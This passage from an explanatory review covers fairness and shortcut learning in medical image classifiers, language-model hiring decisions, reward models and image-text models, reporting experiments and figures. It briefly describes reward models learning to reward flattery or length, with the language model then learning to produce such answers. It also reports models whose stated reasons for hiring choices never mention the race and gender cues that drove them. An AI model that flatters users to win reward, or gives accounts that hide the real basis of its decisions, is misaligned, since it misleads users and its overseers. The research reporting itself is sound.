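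Kina and Petersen tested two methods. The first adds a penalty during training if average scores differ between patients with and without drains, among either the sick or the healthy. The second recalibrates the model's scores after training, separately for patients with and without drains, using validation data weighted so that sick and healthy patients count equally.

The training images came from CheXpert, and 75% of the sick patients and 25% of the healthy ones had drains. The table gives the AUROC on two test sets. In the first, all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones have drains. In the second, all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones do. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are foundation models with frozen features.

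| Network | Method | Drains point to the right answer | Drains point to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet | Last layer refitted on balanced data | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | Ordinary training | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibration | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | Ordinary training | 0.898 | 0.642 |
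| MedImageInsight | Recalibration | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| MedImageInsight | Training penalty | 0.773 | 0.890 |

Recalibration made the DenseNet perform equally well on both test sets without retraining it. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had learned the signs of a collapsed lung but that its final layers gave too much weight to the drain. Recalibration may have gone too far for the two foundation models, since they then did better when the drain was misleading.

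These figures are uncertain because the test data had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. An AUROC of 0.73 from so few patients has a standard error of about 0.07. The drain labels came from a classifier with an AUROC of 0.84, though Kina and Petersen kept only the images on which it was most confident. Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. If recalibration preserves the order of scores within each drain group, it cannot make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones among those without drains.

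Kina and Petersen did not report results for women and men, and equal performance across drain groups does not guarantee equal performance across sexes. A model could detect 80% of cases in men and 60% in women, with or without a drain. If both drain groups have the same mix of sexes, the model's detection rate is the same in both groups despite the 20-point gap between men and women.

Levelling down is also less of a concern for drain groups than for women and men. Patients with drains are not a group that needs protection from discrimination, and a model that becomes less accurate for them may do little harm, because their doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

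Kina and Petersen suggest that calibrating groups to equal prevalence may also be a better aim for fairness in general. That would be risky where base rates really differ. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, and a hospital calibrates both groups to 10%. A patient with an uninformative X-ray would then score 10% in either group, which is half the true risk for an older patient and five times the true risk for a younger one.

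## Language models, reward models and image-text models

A chest X-ray classifier has one task, so its developers can decide once whether sex should influence its output. A general language model is used for many tasks, and sex is relevant to only some of them. A person's sex should not affect whether the model recommends them for a job interview, but it does determine whether the US military draft applies to them.

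Many requests also have no correct answer on record. For example, nobody knows how rejected job applicants would have performed, so researchers cannot divide applicants by true label and calculate worst-group accuracy or equalized odds. They usually test invariance instead, by changing a name or pronoun in the prompt and counting how often the model's answer changes.

Robustness methods are harder to apply for a similar reason, because someone has to choose the groups. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapts group DRO to language models that learn by filling in missing words. It groups training sentences by demographic topic, such as gender or religion, so sentences about women and sentences about men belong to the same group. A low loss on that group does not require equal treatment. If "his" is more common than "her" in sentences about doctors' research, a model can reduce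 its loss by favouring "his". Gandhi and colleagues report that their method reduced bias with little drop in performance, but the objective alone does not guarantee less bias.

### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

Earlier studies gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name or pronouns, and found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked in prompts more like those an employer would write. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and four versions of the anti-bias instruction. To some prompts they added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. In some they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of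 candidates.

They measured bias as the difference between groups in the share of candidates the model recommended for interview. Each résumé appeared under both Black and white names, so qualifications were identical across groups. Equal recommendation rates therefore could not conflict with accuracy, whereas they do when base rates differ.

With simple prompts, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. Adding text from Meta's careers page raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the models were also told to be highly selective. The largest gap averaged over the four anti-bias instructions was 12 points, and some combinations of model,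 context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. It described her government experience as transferable but counted his against him. Removing names would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés that listed membership of a college alumni group, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

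A developer who tested only the simple prompts would have thought these models were fair. Their fairness did not carry over to new conditions, much as small gaps at one hospital often did not carry over to another.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal representations. In each layer, they averaged the internal values over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for race. They did the same for gender. If u is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two group averages along it, the edit replaces a vector of internal values v with

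v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

While the model runs, the edit sets each vector's value along the race direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, for every word and in every layer. If the averages are 3 and 1, every vector gets the value 2 along that direction, and its other components stay the same. Like the linear erasure used on medical image models, this leaves any nonlinear traces of the attribute in place. Setting the value to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

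The directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts, but they worked on the real résumés. All the gaps fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below 1, including those caused by college names. The table shows the drop in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
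|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. This is plausible for Mistral, whose average rate fell by 6.8 points. Lowering the rate for Black candidates by 11 points, to match white candidates, would reduce the average by 5.5 points. If so, equality came from rejecting more Black candidates. That is less objectionable than levelling down in cancer screening, because applicants compete for a limited number of interviews.

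The explanation cannot account for all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate for Black women would have increased the average by only 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient overall. There is no record of who deserved an interview, so it is unknown whether the model's decisions got better or worse.

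The prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. The edit requires access to a model's internal values, so Karvonen and Marks tried it only on open models. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Swapping a gender word in medical notes

Hospital records do have labels, so researchers can measure accuracy and invariance together. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They asked about every patient twice, changing only whether the patient was a man or a woman. This changed the model's answer about gout for 9.7% of patients and its answer about hypertension for 53.5%.

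When the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, because the notes and the correct label are the same. At least 26.75% of the answers about hypertension were therefore wrong. A model that is accurate on both versions of the notes must be nearly invariant to the swap, although a model that diagnosed everyone would also be invariant, and it would be useless.

Sakib and colleagues developed a correction that does not need to know which feature is the shortcut. It reads how strongly each layer of the network favours "yes" or "no", and compares an early layer with the last one:

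- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown, it pushes the model towards that answer. This can correct an error because the answer a model writes sometimes differs from the one its layers favour.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The share of patients whose diagnosis depended on the gender word fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. The share rose for two diseases, the same two where the method hurt accuracy most. Accuracy and invariance therefore improved or worsened together. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected more errors (35.7%) but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

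These figures do not show whether the errors fell more heavily on women or men. If half the changed answers favoured women and half favoured men, the equalized-odds gap could be zero even with a change rate of 53.5%.

### When a model should distinguish between groups

Invariance is the wrong goal if the correct answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike. A model that ignored race and gender completely would score perfectly on such tests, but it would fail to recognize that a shop with a no-headwear rule may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

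Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four are about facts, including US law, the religious make-up of countries and which groups could argue for asylum. The other four are about values, such as which of two statements is more harmful. In half the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculate two scores:

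difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

N is the number of questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of those that the model answers correctly, and F is the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat both alike. If N is 1,000, A is 600 and F is 200, the model's difference awareness is A/N, or 60%, and its contextual awareness is A/(A + F), or 75%.

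A model that always treats groups alike is right on every question where it should do so and wrong on every question where it should treat them differently. If the two kinds of question are themselves counted as groups, the model's worst-group accuracy is zero.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score a third. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but with these instructions it answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

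The benchmarks about values have debatable answers. One is about whether there should be more effort to increase the representation of Black Americans in certain occupations, and an opponent of affirmative action would score the answers differently. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. The factual benchmarks are harder to dismiss, because the attribute is a real cause of the correct answer and a model that ignores it is wrong.

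Editing race and gender directions could cause the same failure if the edit were applied to every request. Karvonen and Marks designed their edit for particular decisions, and a company could apply it to hiring alone. They did not test whether the edited models could still answer questions that depend on differences between groups.

### Effects on attributes that nobody targeted

Training a model to ignore one attribute can also change how it handles others. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, call this bias spillover. They trained three small language models on questions about gender and tested them on nine attributes, using the BBQ benchmark.

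Half the BBQ questions are ambiguous. In one, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, the question is which is the bad teacher, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include information that settles the question. Paraschou and colleagues paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of 3,847 gender questions and trained the models to prefer the right one.

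Total accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, despite a loss that is not visible in the totals. The table shows accuracy on questions about physical appearance.

| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

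After training, the models were better at using evidence about a person's appearance but more likely to make a judgment when they had no such evidence. Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, whose loss was small and whose published significance values include 1.611, which is impossible.

Most of the spillover was beneficial. On ambiguous questions about race, for example, accuracy rose by 6.6 points for Mistral and 11.6 for Llama. But the benefits varied by attribute, as a comparison of the best and worst attributes on ambiguous questions shows. The comparison includes gender and counts questions about transgender people separately.

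| Model | Lowest accuracy, before | Lowest accuracy, after | Difference between highest and lowest, before | Difference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 76.6% | 17.8 points | 22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1% | 43.3% | 32.7 points | 46.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.4% | 77.8% | 30.0 points | 22.2 points |

All three models improved by a worst-group standard because their lowest accuracy rose, but two got worse by a standard of equality because the difference in accuracy between attributes grew. However, these differences are between topics, some of which may have harder questions. Accuracy also does not show whether a wrong answer followed a stereotype or went against it.

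The losses resemble what happens when a classifier uses several shortcuts and developers remove only one. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study of ordinary classifiers in which making a model fairer for one attribute made it less fair for another in 57.5% of cases on average. Paraschou and colleagues trained and tested on questions in the same format, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning that format.

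### Demographic cues in reward models

Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, which scores answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. A reward model can pick up shortcuts from the comparisons. If better answers tend to be longer, it may reward length, and if people like answers that agree with them, it may reward flattery. It can pick up demographic cues in the same way. Suppose annotators favour answers that recommend a man for a job, and the reward model learns to add one point for this. It then predicts that people will prefer the answer recommending a man 73% of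 the time when two answers are equally good, and the language model learns to recommend men more often.

Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the reward model's training, so if a user's name added the same amount to both scores, its effect would cancel out. A name in the question can do harm only if it changes how the answers compare, for instance if simpler explanations score relatively higher when the name is a woman's.

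*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists discrimination as a shortcut, along with length, flattery and superficial keywords. Its method, CARD, first learns to split the representation of a text into two parts. One part must be statistically independent of the shortcut, and the two together must contain enough information to reconstruct the text. The reward model then uses only the independent part. Ng and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the shortcut affects the text, this part keeps all the information unrelated to the shortcut.

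They compared CARD with CRM, another 2025 method, which penalizes a reward model for depending on the shortcut. In the flattery test, "Yes, you are right" mostly accompanied correct answers in training, but this link weakened or reversed in the test data. In the keyword test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour in training and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy over the test sets.

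| Reward model | Flattery | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the most robust, but 63% is not far above guessing, and all the models were small. Ng and colleagues did not test either method on demographic cues or compare results between groups of people, so the experiments measured robustness but not fairness.

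Under the theory, if the reward model uses only information that is independent of a demographic cue, its scores satisfy demographic parity. Parity is appropriate only if answers with the cue are, on average, as good as answers without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that their approach can work without labels for the shortcut, by comparing several annotators and keeping only the features that influence all of them. This removes individual annotators' quirks, but it assumes that no shortcut influences every annotator. The method could not distinguish a prejudice they all shared from a genuine preference.

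### Do larger image-text models rely less on shortcuts?

Image-text models can classify photographs by matching them to phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", without being trained for that task. A model can use gender as a shortcut when matching that phrase, but it needs gender to match "a photo of a woman", so developers cannot simply remove gender from the model.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and worst-group accuracy on two tasks with shortcuts. In the CelebA hair task, the shortcut is gender, and in UrbanCars, the shortcuts are the background and a second object. The table gives rank correlations across the models, followed by the average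 change when only the model's size increased.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change in a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger models did better on CelebA across the whole collection, but not when compared with smaller models that had the same design and training data. The overall correlation therefore probably reflects other advantages of large models, such as better data. Size had no consistent effect on UrbanCars, where the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 matched comparisons and the smaller one in 13.

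In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both shortcuts pointed to the right answer and 0.16 where both pointed to the wrong one. This suggests that larger models may be better at using context, which helps when the context is typical. If so, the accuracy gap between typical and atypical pictures could grow with model size even if worst-group accuracy stays the same.

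Sarridis and colleagues recommend well-chosen training data over size. They note that models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The models also differed in design, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone, and other pairs give the recommendation less support. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered datasets of a billion examples both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although on CelebA filtering was associated with a higher average, 81.1% compared with 52.7%.

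The best model on CelebA reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% without any training on the hair task, about the same as group DRO's 88.9%. Sarridis and colleagues did not report fairness gaps, but a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% means the equalized-odds gap between women and men is at most 10.8 points. Among the models that did well on both tasks, the same model had the highest worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, 86.4%. A much larger model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored only 31.2% there, so a developer who chose between them by overall accuracy could easily pick the one that relied more on shortcuts.
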